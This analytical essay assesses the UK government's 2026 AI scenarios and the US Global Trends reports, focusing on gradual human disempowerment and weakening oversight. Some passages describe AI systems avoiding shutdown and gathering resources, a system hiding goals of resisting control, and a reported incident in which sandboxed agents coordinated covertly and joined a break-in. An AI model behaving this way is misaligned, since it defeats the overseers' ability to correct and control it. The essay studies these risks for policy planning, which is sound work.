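Open Frontier has almost the same AI, but conflict in East Asia has disrupted the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because they need less computing power and have nearly caught up with the best proprietary ones. These systems are less secure than those in Slow Burn, but firms in technology, finance and professional services still give them considerable autonomy and lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals launch long automated cyberattacks, and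 operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and avoids being shut down.

The slow change in Open Frontier happens between countries. Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe, China sets the technical standards in practice, and Western regulators' rules have little effect on the most widely used models. A government could lose much of its influence over AI this way without any incident it would want to investigate. But the narrative gives more space to cyberattacks, and workshop participants would probably spend more time on them too.

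### Keeping people in the loop

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. But law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have. Pay grows at rates last seen in the 2000s. Workers spend the extra money, restaurants and builders hire more people, and unemployment stays the same.

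Some of the harms in this scenario are easy to overlook because everyone is doing well. Workers' cognitive skills decline, which is a particular concern in high-stakes industries, and many can't do their jobs properly when the AI fails. The Government Office for Science mentions this only briefly, under labour displacement, but it undermines the scenario's main safeguard. Human oversight is useful only if people can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A radiologist who has approved AI readings for five years, while making few of her own, may have lost that ability even though the hospital still records her work as human oversight.

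In its outlook to 2040, the office admits that the social, legal and physical reasons for keeping people involved may stop applying to more and more occupations.

Augmented Growth is the obvious favourite among the five scenarios, which could cause problems in backcasting. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article about the set, teams begin by choosing a scenario they find desirable. The office's own instructions also let teams write their own vision. That is the better option, because teams that adopt Augmented Growth whole will be planning for its loss of skills as well as its boom.

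### How people lose influence in Transformation Economy

Transformation Economy has the same AI as Augmented Growth but a very different labour market. The difference starts with cost, because from 2029 an AI replacement is much cheaper than hiring a person for the same job. The Government Office for Science assumes that firms which use AI heavily will substantially outcompete those that don't, so employers may adopt AI even if they dislike doing so. Start-ups built around AI disrupt slower companies, which encourages other businesses to accept legal risks they would otherwise have avoided.

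Most firms then automate many of the jobs people can do remotely, and large companies can operate with very few staff. New jobs appear where work requires manual skill, physical presence or human contact, or where regulation forbids automation. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, many with lower pay and less security. Firms still want experts but have largely stopped recruiting beginners, so labour shortages develop as the experts leave.

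Suppose 1,000 office workers in a town earn £40,000 each, and their employers replace 200 of them with AI. A hundred find new jobs at £28,000, and the other hundred claim benefits. Total wages fall 13%, from £40 million to £34.8 million, so the government collects less tax on wages while paying out more in welfare. The employers save £8 million. If they pay £2 million of that to an AI supplier, the effect on the town depends a lot on who gets the remaining £6 million. Lower prices or dividends to local shareholders would bring some of it back to the town's shops.

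In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, UK firms increasingly rely on data centres in the rest of Europe, and profits in finance and professional services go abroad. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Consumers spend less, which offsets nearly all the growth otherwise expected from advanced AI. Revenue from taxes on wages falls while the welfare bill rises. This account of the public finances is much more convincing than the one in the equivalent 2023 scenario, where tax revenue rises without explanation.

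Managers lose influence at the same time. AI agents carry out whole projects, while people supervise teams of agents and give final approval to major strategic decisions. People override the agents less and less, and human influence over decisions gradually erodes. The office doesn't explain why overrides become rarer. Automation bias would be enough to explain it, and competition could also discourage careful review, since a competitor who doesn't read the agents' proposals at all will be faster.

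The UK similarly relies on foreign technology for productivity and defence, and its access to the best systems depends partly on whom it sides with. Ministers still choose their policies, but another government now determines the consequences of some of those choices.

In the outlook to 2040, the office goes further and writes that even if AI systems remain secure, people "will likely become increasingly disempowered" as they delegate more key decisions. This is a strong claim for a document that gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It is also easy to miss, because it comes at the end of a paragraph about sudden breakthroughs and security risks, and the key findings at the front of the document don't repeat it.

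Elsewhere in the outlook, the office suggests that labour displacement could require a new social contract, since people now contribute labour in exchange for resources. Its concern is how people will get an income once nobody needs their work. A generous benefit would solve that problem but would not address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, because the recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever pays it.

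The outlook is also inconsistent about jobs. In one paragraph, displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, which may stabilise unemployment. In the next, unemployment keeps rising unless somebody intervenes. Both are possible, but they call for different policies, because a government would have millions of badly paid workers in the first case and millions of unemployed people in the second.

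### The same habit in Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI automates its own research and by 2029 outperforms experts at almost everything. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best systems. China is close behind, and both sides put speed before safety. The leading system, which already runs critical infrastructure, developed goals during training that its developers never intended, including resisting control, and it hides them well.

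People in Take-Off also keep the right to sign off big decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the system more room to pursue its own goals. The same habit slowly reduces managers' influence in Transformation Economy, but Take-Off treats it mainly as an opportunity for a dangerous machine. Officials who read only Take-Off, the more dramatic scenario, could conclude that better safety research would solve the problem. If that research succeeded, the result would resemble Transformation Economy, where the systems are mostly safe but managers stop overriding them anyway.

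In Take-Off, again only half of the replaced workers find new jobs and unemployment is even higher, but the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom. Owners of assets spend more on luxury goods and investment surges, which makes up for everyone else's lost spending. This is one of the office's two answers to the workshop participants who had wondered how an economy could grow without the spending of the unemployed. The other is Transformation Economy, in which the economy barely grows.

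The second answer should worry a government more than the first. If consumer spending collapses, companies lose sales and have a selfish reason to want ordinary people to have money. In Take-Off that reason is much weaker, because the economy no longer relies on most people as workers or customers. This is very close to the condition Kulveit and colleagues describe. The Government Office for Science presents it as a fact about how growth is distributed and doesn't ask how it would affect politics.

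### What the framing leaves out

The Government Office for Science acknowledges several limits in the scenarios. It calls their framing "techno-political", meaning that they are about how the six uncertainties affect one another. None of the six is devoted to society, and societal impacts are one of five topics under adoption. The office suggests that users work out for themselves what each future would mean for loneliness, inequality, job quality or people's interest in education.

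Leaving so much to users means that social changes appear mostly as results and seldom as causes. Public opposition does hold back adoption in Slow Burn, and the office concedes that trust could be one of the most important factors. Its earlier project on cutting emissions had already used trust in institutions as an axis. Doing the same here might have produced two futures with the same AI and the same economy that differed in whether citizens could still get a decision reversed.

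Another limit is the assumption that better AI generally leads to more use. The office warns that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or laws impede its use. It doesn't list the reverse, mediocre AI in use everywhere, as a limitation, although its own evidence makes that outcome quite plausible. In early 2026 only about one in four UK firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. The office also cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that people use AI for a fraction of what it can already do. AI use could therefore grow for years even if the technology didn't improve.

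The security scale also fails to capture gradual loss of human influence. A scenario scores well if AI systems act as intended and would obey human orders, even if people have stopped giving them. Transformation Economy therefore gets a 4, although people in it are steadily losing influence over decisions. In its review of evidence, the office names the gradual outsourcing of decisions as a way to lose control of AI, alongside hostile systems and failures in critical infrastructure. But it lists all three under security, a label that will naturally make readers think of attacks and malfunctions.

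The short horizon weakens Transformation Economy the most. The job losses begin in 2029 and the narrative ends in 2030, so mass unemployment, the collapse in recruitment, the squeeze on public finances and the decline in overrides all have to fit into two years at most. The office calls the shifts in the workforce "large and sudden", but some of these processes can't happen that fast. Graduates whom nobody hires in 2029, for example, would have become senior professionals in the 2040s, and nobody would notice their absence until then. The outlooks to 2040 are a sensible remedy, but each is a few paragraphs long and has no scores, so they are of little use in a workshop.

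The policy-off rule still limits what the scenarios can show. The high-displacement scenarios assume that no universal basic income, regulation or public backlash has stopped the process, so readers can't use Transformation Economy to estimate how likely disempowerment is.

### The slowest path and the AI of late 2026

Departments will tend to use Slow Burn and Open Frontier as their low cases, so it matters whether AI has already advanced beyond them. On the slowest path, which these two scenarios share, AI in 2030 beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and cybersecurity. It supports scientific advances but can't drive breakthroughs by itself, and it is still limited at producing novel insights and at open-ended tasks. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements. The middle path is the first on which AI also far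 outperforms experts in mathematics.

Mathematics reached that point early. In May 2026, a month before the scenarios came out, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

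In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI can do more than hunt for counterexamples, which arguably takes more patience than insight. The slowest path for 2030 was therefore out of date in mathematics before the end of 2026.

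In office work, by contrast, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks it gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the share in March, but it still left more than half to people. The slow path's claim that skilled people remain better at judgement also still held up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

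Security problems had developed faster than the mild scenarios allow for. In Slow Burn, the typical mishap is an agent deleting somebody's emails. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Open Frontier, which includes coordinated rogue systems, is a better guide to this kind of incident.

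Slow Burn can still serve as a low case for a benefits office or a county council, where reliability and law matter more than brilliance, but it is too low for science policy. It also wrongly confines job losses to junior and routine work. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, who are junior but whose work is not routine. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

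### Who has used the scenarios

According to the Government Office for Science, departments have widely used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and the scenarios remain in regular demand. The office doesn't say which policies the departments tested or what they changed afterwards. For the new set, it gives one detailed example, from the Department of Health and Social Care.

The health department adapted the framework instead of inventing futures of its own. It took high AI capability as given, on the grounds that the question for health and care is how the UK will deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a new meaning:

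- Access became a matter of having the infrastructure and skills to use AI on a large scale, and of the dependencies this creates.
- Security became the question of whether governance can manage risk without making the UK less competitive.
- Adoption covered how deeply AI is integrated, and whether this builds the country's own capability or locks it into somebody else's platform.
- Global cooperation turned into a choice between building AI and buying it, along with the UK's influence on international standards.

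Labour displacement isn't on the list. The department considered the workforce when it assessed the effects of each scenario, but it seems to have treated jobs as something AI affects, not as an uncertainty that could change the direction of the whole system.

It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each beyond 2030 to put the health system under more strain. It examined them from two angles. One was strategic and covered readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive position. The other covered the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Staff then interviewed people from the AI sector, clinicians, regulators, academics and other officials, asking whether the scenarios were credible and what opportunities and threats each would bring. They anonymised the transcripts, coded them by theme and used the results to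 refine the scenarios.

The revision is careful, and its longer horizon suits slow change better than the original's, but the department weakened the set by dropping two scenarios. The health service could easily end up with cheap, fallible AI that spreads through surgeries and care homes because everyone can afford it. Open Frontier, one of the dropped scenarios, was the only one that came close to this future. The case study explains the method in detail but doesn't name a strategy that the department changed as a result.

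The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero made lighter use of the revised scenarios. Its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), which asked the energy industry for evidence in September 2026, cites them as a guide to what is uncertain, then tests a future of its own in which the energy system largely runs itself. Pressure to automate is already visible in the number of instructions the national control room issues to balance the electricity system, which rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

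In the department's scenario, every battery, wind farm and car charger has an AI agent, and the agents coordinate continuously. An operator in the control room remains responsible for the network but can't meaningfully check the decisions of a system that processes thousands of variables a second. Whoever holds formal authority, practical control lies in how the agents carry out decisions. A private company that manages many customers' devices could begin to shape local prices in ways that the network operator, with its older tools, can't fully see. Staff gradually lose the expertise to diagnose a failure or step in. Neighbourhoods with few smart meters could keep coming last because the system has less data on them, even though nobody decided they should.

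This is a better account of gradual change than any in the cross-government set, probably because it covers a single system that the department understands. The UK government also suggests steps officials could take: introducing AI in stages, running it alongside human operators before handing over responsibility, and keeping the ability to return to less autonomous modes. These are still ideas for discussion. Responses were due by 6 November 2026 and will inform a strategy on AI for clean energy, so the document, like the health case study, doesn't record a changed decision.

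### Answers to the five questions

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another? Yes, and more clearly than in 2023. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same technology and part ways over whether firms keep people involved. Without the job losses, Transformation Economy would hardly exist. Dependence on companions and the decay of skills are still scenery, and either could disappear from its narrative without changing the rest.

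2. Does the report explain cause and effect? For jobs and public finances it does, from the price of an AI worker through to the tax base. The loss of managers' influence gets a single sentence in the narrative and no explanation. The energy department's account of the control room shows how much more the office could have said.

3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? Within the economy the links are strong, and some of them are stabilising, as when higher wages in Augmented Growth create jobs in hospitality and construction. The chain breaks off at politics. Transformation Economy includes mass protests and a government short of revenue, but nothing about whether ministers who get less from workers, and need more from AI companies, would start to treat the two differently.

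4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? Yes. Transformation Economy and its outlook to 2040 are explicit about it, where the 2023 scenarios had only fragments and a wildcard.

5. Does the report name signs to watch? There is no list, and the guidance tells users to ask themselves what they would need to measure. The annexes contain some good candidates, such as the cost of using AI for a job compared with that of employing a person. Another comes from the AI Security Institute, which studied over 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets and trade, where earlier ones had mostly let it read and analyse data. A department could repeat that count every year. Nobody has proposed counting how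 often managers overrule their AI systems, although Transformation Economy depends on that number falling.

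## The US Global Trends reports and their cancellation in 2025

The National Intelligence Council, which produces longer-term analysis for the US intelligence community, published seven editions of Global Trends between 1997 and 2021, starting long before the UK government had any AI scenarios. The reports covered the whole world and subjects from fish stocks to nuclear weapons, which limited the space for AI. The seventh edition describes slow political change in more detail than either set of UK scenarios, but gives AI only a small part in it. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence abolished the unit that wrote the reports and withdrew the eighth edition, which its staff had already drafted.

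### A briefing for new administrations

The council published an edition about every four years, so that a new administration would have it while developing its national security strategy. The first edition, in 1997, looked ahead to 2010, and the seventh, in 2021, looked ahead to 2040. The time horizon grew from thirteen years to nineteen, which is far longer than in the UK's AI scenarios.

The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group wrote the seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040* (2021). Its staff reviewed earlier editions, commissioned research and talked to people outside the intelligence world, including high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa and business leaders in Asia. In the *Acknowledgements*, they also thanked officers from the CIA, the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Defense.

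The reports came from an intelligence body, but they were public, recommended no policies, and did not represent the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. The council called them more speculative than most intelligence assessments. A president who disliked an edition could therefore ignore it without overruling his own agencies.

### How the council built the 2040 edition

*Global Trends 2040* has three layers, and the council was less confident in each successive layer. The first covers four structural forces: demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The council chose these partly because it thought it could project them with reasonable confidence. Population is the most reliable of the four to project, since most people who will be of working age in 2040 had already been born when the report came out.

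The second layer covers how people respond to these forces in societies, states and the international system. It is less certain because it depends on human choices. The third layer consists of five scenarios for 2040, which the National Intelligence Council's *Executive Summary* derives from three questions: how severe global challenges will be, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will prioritize.

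These questions are far broader than the UK's six critical uncertainties, and none is about technology. The council also didn't publish scores or a list of rejected combinations, so readers can't tell which other futures it considered.

The National Intelligence Council put technology in the first layer, as a structural force alongside ageing, so AI became part of the background to every scenario. Yet the council conceded in its technology chapter, also online separately as *Structural Forces*, that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a transformative product is hard to see. This description largely fits a critical uncertainty, and if the council had treated AI as one, it could have written two futures that differed mainly in how far machines had taken over human work.

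### Five futures, mostly about geopolitics

| Scenario | The world in 2040 | Technology | People and their governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The US and its allies lead | Rapid advances cause an economic boom | Better services restore trust |
| A World Adrift | Nobody leads, though China gains most | It provides few solutions | Rich democracies are divided and deadlocked |
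| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China trade and compete | Innovation keeps problems manageable for rich countries | People rally behind their governments |
| Separate Silos | Countries retreat into closed blocs | Innovation withers | States increase surveillance and mix democratic with authoritarian methods |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | The EU and China lead a coalition after a global famine | Money goes into food, climate and health | A mass movement forces governments to act |

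In the first three scenarios, global problems worsen gradually, and the scenarios differ mainly in how the US-China rivalry turns out. The other two depict more radical change. Globalisation breaks down in Separate Silos, and a food catastrophe in the early 2030s brings down governments in Tragedy and Mobilization.

Technology varies between the scenarios mostly because politics varies. In Renaissance of Democracies, open societies innovate faster because their governments, companies and universities share research, while repression drives scientists out of China and Russia. In Separate Silos, innovation declines because countries can no longer attract foreign talent. The council never builds a scenario around an unexpected development in AI and its political effects.

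A World Adrift is the most useful scenario for a reader interested in slow change. Environmental, health and economic crises emerge gradually and sporadically during the 2020s. This makes them harder to deal with, because governments never get the money or political support for more than emergency relief and short-term stimulus. Frustrated citizens protest, but the opposition movements can't agree on what they want. Policy swings sharply from one government to the next, investors hold back, and growth slows, which leaves even less money for education and research.

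Tragedy and Mobilization does the opposite. In one incident, thousands die during three days of violence in Philadelphia after rumours about bread shortages spread on social media. Young people across the world then join a movement for radical change, and voters accept sacrifices they would previously have rejected.

Together, the two scenarios suggest that societies reform after a catastrophe but fail to reform when harm is gradual. The council had climate change and public debt in mind, but the same would apply to a gradual loss of influence to AI. Davidson's reassurance that a gradual problem leaves time to respond seems weaker given that the governments in A World Adrift have plenty of time but can't agree on how to use it.

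### Jobs, surveillance and information

The National Intelligence Council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, from healthcare to crop yields. Its definition of AI includes artificial general intelligence, but no such system appears in its scenarios.

The council was fairly optimistic about jobs. It cited studies estimating that automation could eliminate 9% of existing jobs and radically change about a third within 15 to 20 years. But it thought new technologies would probably create more jobs than they destroyed, as they had in the past. It quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that by 2025 automation would create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million.

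The edition also connects automation with ageing, which neither set of UK scenarios does in any detail. If the retirement age stays the same, South Korea will lose 23% of its working-age population over two decades, Japan 19% and Germany 13%. Companies in these countries will automate because they can't find enough workers. Suppose ten of a factory's hundred employees retire and the owner replaces eight with robots. The other ninety keep their jobs, but eight young people may not be hired. In a country with a growing workforce, the same robots would be more likely to put people out of work or push wages down.

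In a box headed "Could 2040 be jobless?", the council wrote that total employment might fall at first if old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Some economists wondered whether machines could improve so quickly that job losses would persist. Automation had so far mostly replaced people in middle-skill jobs, such as machine operators and office clerks, but the council thought it might increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university lecturers.

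The optimistic forecast rests on past experience, which is a poor guide if machines can do the new jobs too. The council mentioned that possibility in one sentence and didn't explore it. It connected AI with public finances only to say that higher productivity could help governments provide more services, reduce debt and pay for an ageing population. It did not consider that a government which taxes wages might lose revenue as AI replaces workers, as happens in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario.

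The five scenarios contain even less about automation and jobs than the economics chapter. In Competitive Coexistence, several rich countries with ageing populations have set up guest worker programmes to fill important service jobs, so machines have evidently not made those workers unnecessary. The council attributes the job losses that help cause Separate Silos partly to globalisation and doesn't mention AI as a reason.

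The report says at least 74 countries had adopted AI surveillance technology from Chinese and Western suppliers by 2018. The council warned that governments can use it to repress people as well as to reduce crime. Digital technology had already made authoritarian regimes more durable by making mass surveillance cheaper, though it had also helped dissidents to organise.

Cheaper surveillance can change how a state works. A dictator who relies on informers and police officers has to keep many people loyal, and some may refuse an order. If software does most of the watching, he needs fewer people. The council described the cheaper surveillance but not the dictator's reduced dependence on people, which is what would worry Kulveit and colleagues.

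The council warned that AI and faster networks could further reduce trust as people struggle to tell what is real. It expected content that algorithms and social media platforms produce to rival expertise in shaping politics, and power to shift towards those who create content and those who decide who sees it. This is close to the cultural part of the gradual disempowerment argument, but the council worried mainly about people splitting into hostile groups with their own versions of the truth, and less about machines gradually changing what everybody wants.

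The council says very little about loss of control. It lists "runaway AI" as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. (It calls these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning that people cause them.) It describes them all as improbable events, so a loss of control that builds up over twenty years has no obvious place on the list. Elsewhere the council says that the level of human involvement in decisions, "if any", will raise ethical concerns. The phrase "if any" allows for a future in which people no longer take part in some decisions, but the council doesn't discuss this further.

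### What people want and what governments deliver

The best part of the 2040 edition is its account of a widening gap between what people demand from governments and what governments can or will deliver. The National Intelligence Council called this gap a disequilibrium and expected it to persist in every region.

Demands grow because decades of rising prosperity and better education have given people higher expectations and more time for politics. They can see online how others live and can organise a protest in days. As growth slows, they also worry about losing what they have gained. Different groups want incompatible things, such as protection for heavy industry and lower emissions.

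Meanwhile, governments face demographic, environmental, economic and technological pressures. They owe more money, have more pensioners to support and must repair more storm damage. When public services fall short of expectations, people trust the government less and turn to those who share their religion, ethnicity or cause. These divisions make it harder to agree on reforms, so public services keep falling short.

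The council backed this up with figures, which is unusual in a foresight report. In 18 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, average satisfaction with how democracy was working fell from 59% in 2010 to 40% in 2018. The communications firm Edelman measured the gap in trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations between well-off, well-educated people who follow the news and everybody else. The gap was 5 percentage points in 2012 and 16 in its 2021 report. In a study the council also cited, 60 of 75 democracies that had declined substantially since 1994 eventually became autocracies.

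AI is not a main cause of this gap. The list of pressures on governments has only two sentences on technological change, and neither mentions AI. According to the council, governments will struggle to keep up with new technology, which will also help individuals and organisations outside the state to challenge its role. Emerging technologies are likely to "aggravate and amplify" social changes but are not solely responsible for them. In the chapter's account of the state, ageing, debt, climate change and rising expectations would widen the gap even without AI.

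This may well have been the right judgement in 2021. Most of the decline in trust that the council documented happened before many people had used a chatbot, so AI could hardly have been its main cause. But the council was writing about the next twenty years, and AI could grow from a minor cause into a major one by 2035.

The edition's most complete account of how technology affects politics runs in the opposite direction. In the Renaissance of Democracies scenario, advances in AI and biotechnology raise productivity. The resulting growth pays for better services and lets governments fight corruption, and people begin to trust them again. This process is also gradual, and the council explains each step, which is more useful to a planner than only stating that trust recovers.

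In *Global Trends 2040*, ordinary people have an increasingly powerful political voice, and the state is too weak to satisfy them. Kulveit and colleagues expect nearly the opposite in their gradual disempowerment argument, where the state may be able to satisfy people but no longer has much reason to. The council's account fits better if protesters can still bring down a government or win concessions, and the gradual disempowerment argument fits better if they can fill the streets for months without affecting output, tax revenue or policy.

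The two processes could also reinforce each other. A government that is short of money and under pressure to improve services has a strong incentive to buy cheap automated ones. For example, a city that can't afford enough housing officers might hire a company to assess applications with AI. Waiting times would fall and people would be pleased. But after ten years, the city would have no staff who understood the criteria, and a new mayor who had promised to change them would have to ask the company what was possible. The gap between demands and services would have narrowed, but the city's voters would have lost influence.

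The council expected companies, charities, religious groups and even criminal organisations to provide more of what governments fail to deliver. It thought the private sector and other non-state actors could replace governments as the main providers of welfare and security. It also pointed out that outside provision doesn't necessarily threaten the state or make services worse. But accountability matters as well as quality, and voters can't remove a supplier as they can a minister.

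### Automation in the two previous editions

Nine years earlier, AI was barely a topic. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) identified individual empowerment and the diffusion of power as two of its four megatrends. According to the blog post *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* (2014), the report sorted important technologies into four groups, one of which was manufacturing and automation, with 3D printing and robotics as the main examples.

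An official summary of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* warned that the new middle classes would feel insecure because a billion workers from developing countries would join the global labour pool. This would put more pressure on people in low-skilled jobs. The council considered people in other countries who were willing to work for less a greater threat to workers than machines.

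Mathew Burrows, the main author of that edition, later moved to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He was more pessimistic in *Global Risks 2035*, which the Council published four years after his government report. He wrote that technology "spares no one" and that robotics, AI and automation could upend skilled as well as unskilled occupations.

The next official edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017), includes a scenario called Islands, which gives AI a larger role than any other scenario in the last three editions. In it, an economist looks back from 2028, twenty years after the financial crisis. ImpactAlpha's *Will the next 20 years be defined by ‘islands,’ ‘orbits’ or ‘communities’?* summarises the economist's account, in which public debt, ageing and falling investment have held back rich countries, automation and AI have proved more disruptive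 than expected, and countries have turned inward.

Islands is therefore a future of slow growth in which new technology changes work and governments have to adjust, as Wladawsky-Berger (2017) noted in a blog post about the report. AI is one of several causes, and debt and ageing might have produced a similar world without it. But the disruption of work helps to explain why Islands differs from the other two futures. Orbits is about rivalry between major powers, and in Communities local governments and private organisations do more of the governing.

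The 2021 edition gave AI more pages but less influence on the scenarios. The council gave it a section in the technology chapter and discussed its effects on jobs at some length, but dropped the idea that automation might push countries towards a different kind of future. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since the council had just watched a virus disrupt every country within months. Four of the five scenarios refer to the pandemic in their first paragraphs or explain how the recovery went.

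The 2017 and 2021 editions of *Global Trends* both covered the gap between what people expect of governments and what governments can deliver. The National Intelligence Council wrote in its 2017 summary that "governing is getting harder", because people would demand security and prosperity while flat revenues, distrust and polarisation limited what governments could do. In slides for the same edition, the council's *Global Trends* team asked whether rising expectations and shrinking capacity might create openings for new providers and new forms of political order. The 2021 edition devoted a chapter to that question.

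### Can anyone tell whether the reports were right?

In 2012 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for measuring the accuracy of expert forecasts, criticised the Global Trends reports as too vague to score. The 2040 edition contains many examples. It says that automation "may increasingly affect more high-income professions", which would be consistent with thousands of lawyers losing their jobs by 2040 or with none losing them.

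Attaching probabilities to its forecasts would let the council score them. Suppose it had put a 70% chance on a measurable outcome, such as a fall in the number of lawyers employed in rich countries by 2030. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If the number fell, the council would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and if it didn't, (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. One score means little, but after a hundred such forecasts the council would know whether its analysts forecast well and on which subjects.

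The council responded that it wrote the scenarios to widen the range of possibilities that policymakers consider, not to predict the future. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council when it began work on Global Trends 2025, has likewise argued that strategic analysis should aim more to help officials shape the future than to predict it. If a warning leads a government to prevent something, the forecast will look wrong even though the report was useful.

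In the opening letter of the 2017 edition, Gregory Treverton, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, explained that he and his colleagues had left the year out of the title because it would convey "false precision". But the council's download page for the series, *Download the Book*, lists the report as *Global Trends 2035*.

This defence works for the scenarios but less well for the other two layers of *Global Trends 2040*, which make many forecasts. The council wrote that automation "almost certainly" would spread quickly in ageing economies and that new jobs were "likely" to outnumber lost ones. Numbers would have made these judgements about probability more useful. The council reported moderate confidence in its regional population projections and less in those for urbanisation and income, so it was evidently willing to distinguish some levels of confidence.

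The people who make scenarios also find it hard not to treat them as predictions. In an article for the Pacific Century Institute, one of the producers of the 2017 edition explained that its scenarios weren't meant as predictions, then wrote that one of them, Orbits, described the track the world seemed to be on.

Vagueness is a bigger problem when change is slow, because no single event will show whether the gap between people and governments has widened. The council had the figures to set a test in advance. For example, it could have said that a trust gap of more than 20 points by 2030 would support its account and one below 10 would count against it.

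### Who read the reports and what they did with them

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* page describes that edition as the most widely distributed in the series up to then. The 2040 edition went to the president and Congress, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, although its public release was much quieter than the earlier launch at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* considered the council most convincing when describing the four structural forces.

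Other foresight teams knew of the Global Trends series. The OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* (2021) links to the series and to Canada's foresight unit in a passage on the OECD's work with experts around the world. The EU has published foresight reports with very similar titles. The link to the series and the similar titles are evidence of contact, but they don't show what anyone borrowed.

None of it amounts to documented influence on a US decision. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says that the series informed planning for decades but gives no example of a plan that changed. Influence is hard to trace partly because the council deliberately avoided recommendations, which could have been compared with later policy. A strategist who read about the gap between people and governments in 2021 could have taken it into account in many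 small ways without citing it, or could have soon forgotten it. When the series came under attack, its supporters could therefore point to its readers and its reputation, but to very few results.

### The cancellation

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation intended to cut her office (ODNI) by nearly 50% and save more than $700 million a year. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group as part of it. The official reasons are in the *Fact Sheet* that ODNI published for the launch.

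ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose, and "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" of using it to push a partisan agenda. It also said that Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and found that it violated professional analytic standards to promote a political agenda that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

The complaint about standards is serious if true, but ODNI doesn't say which standards the draft violated or quote a sentence from it. The complaint about priorities is different because an accurate report can easily conflict with a president's priorities, for instance by describing a danger he would prefer not to spend money on. ODNI doesn't separate the two complaints, so readers can't tell whether the draft was badly argued or merely unwelcome.

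Saving money doesn't seem to have been the main motive either. For three other offices it scaled back or absorbed, ODNI said that other staff already did similar work and estimated annual savings of $7 million to $29 million each. It gave no separate figure for the Strategic Futures Group and named nobody to take over its long-range work. In the same reorganisation, Gabbard told the intelligence community's research agency to focus on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts that might prove irrelevant.

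Former officials told the New York Times that the real problem was the material on climate change, which had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, Straight Arrow News reported. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. He said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without it, and called the attack on the authors' professionalism "basically offensive and wrong".

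Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, made the fullest defence of the reports in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He argued that few other intelligence products were as detached from current policy debates, because the reports looked fifteen to twenty years ahead and identified problems without proposing solutions. He added that earlier editions had foreseen the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

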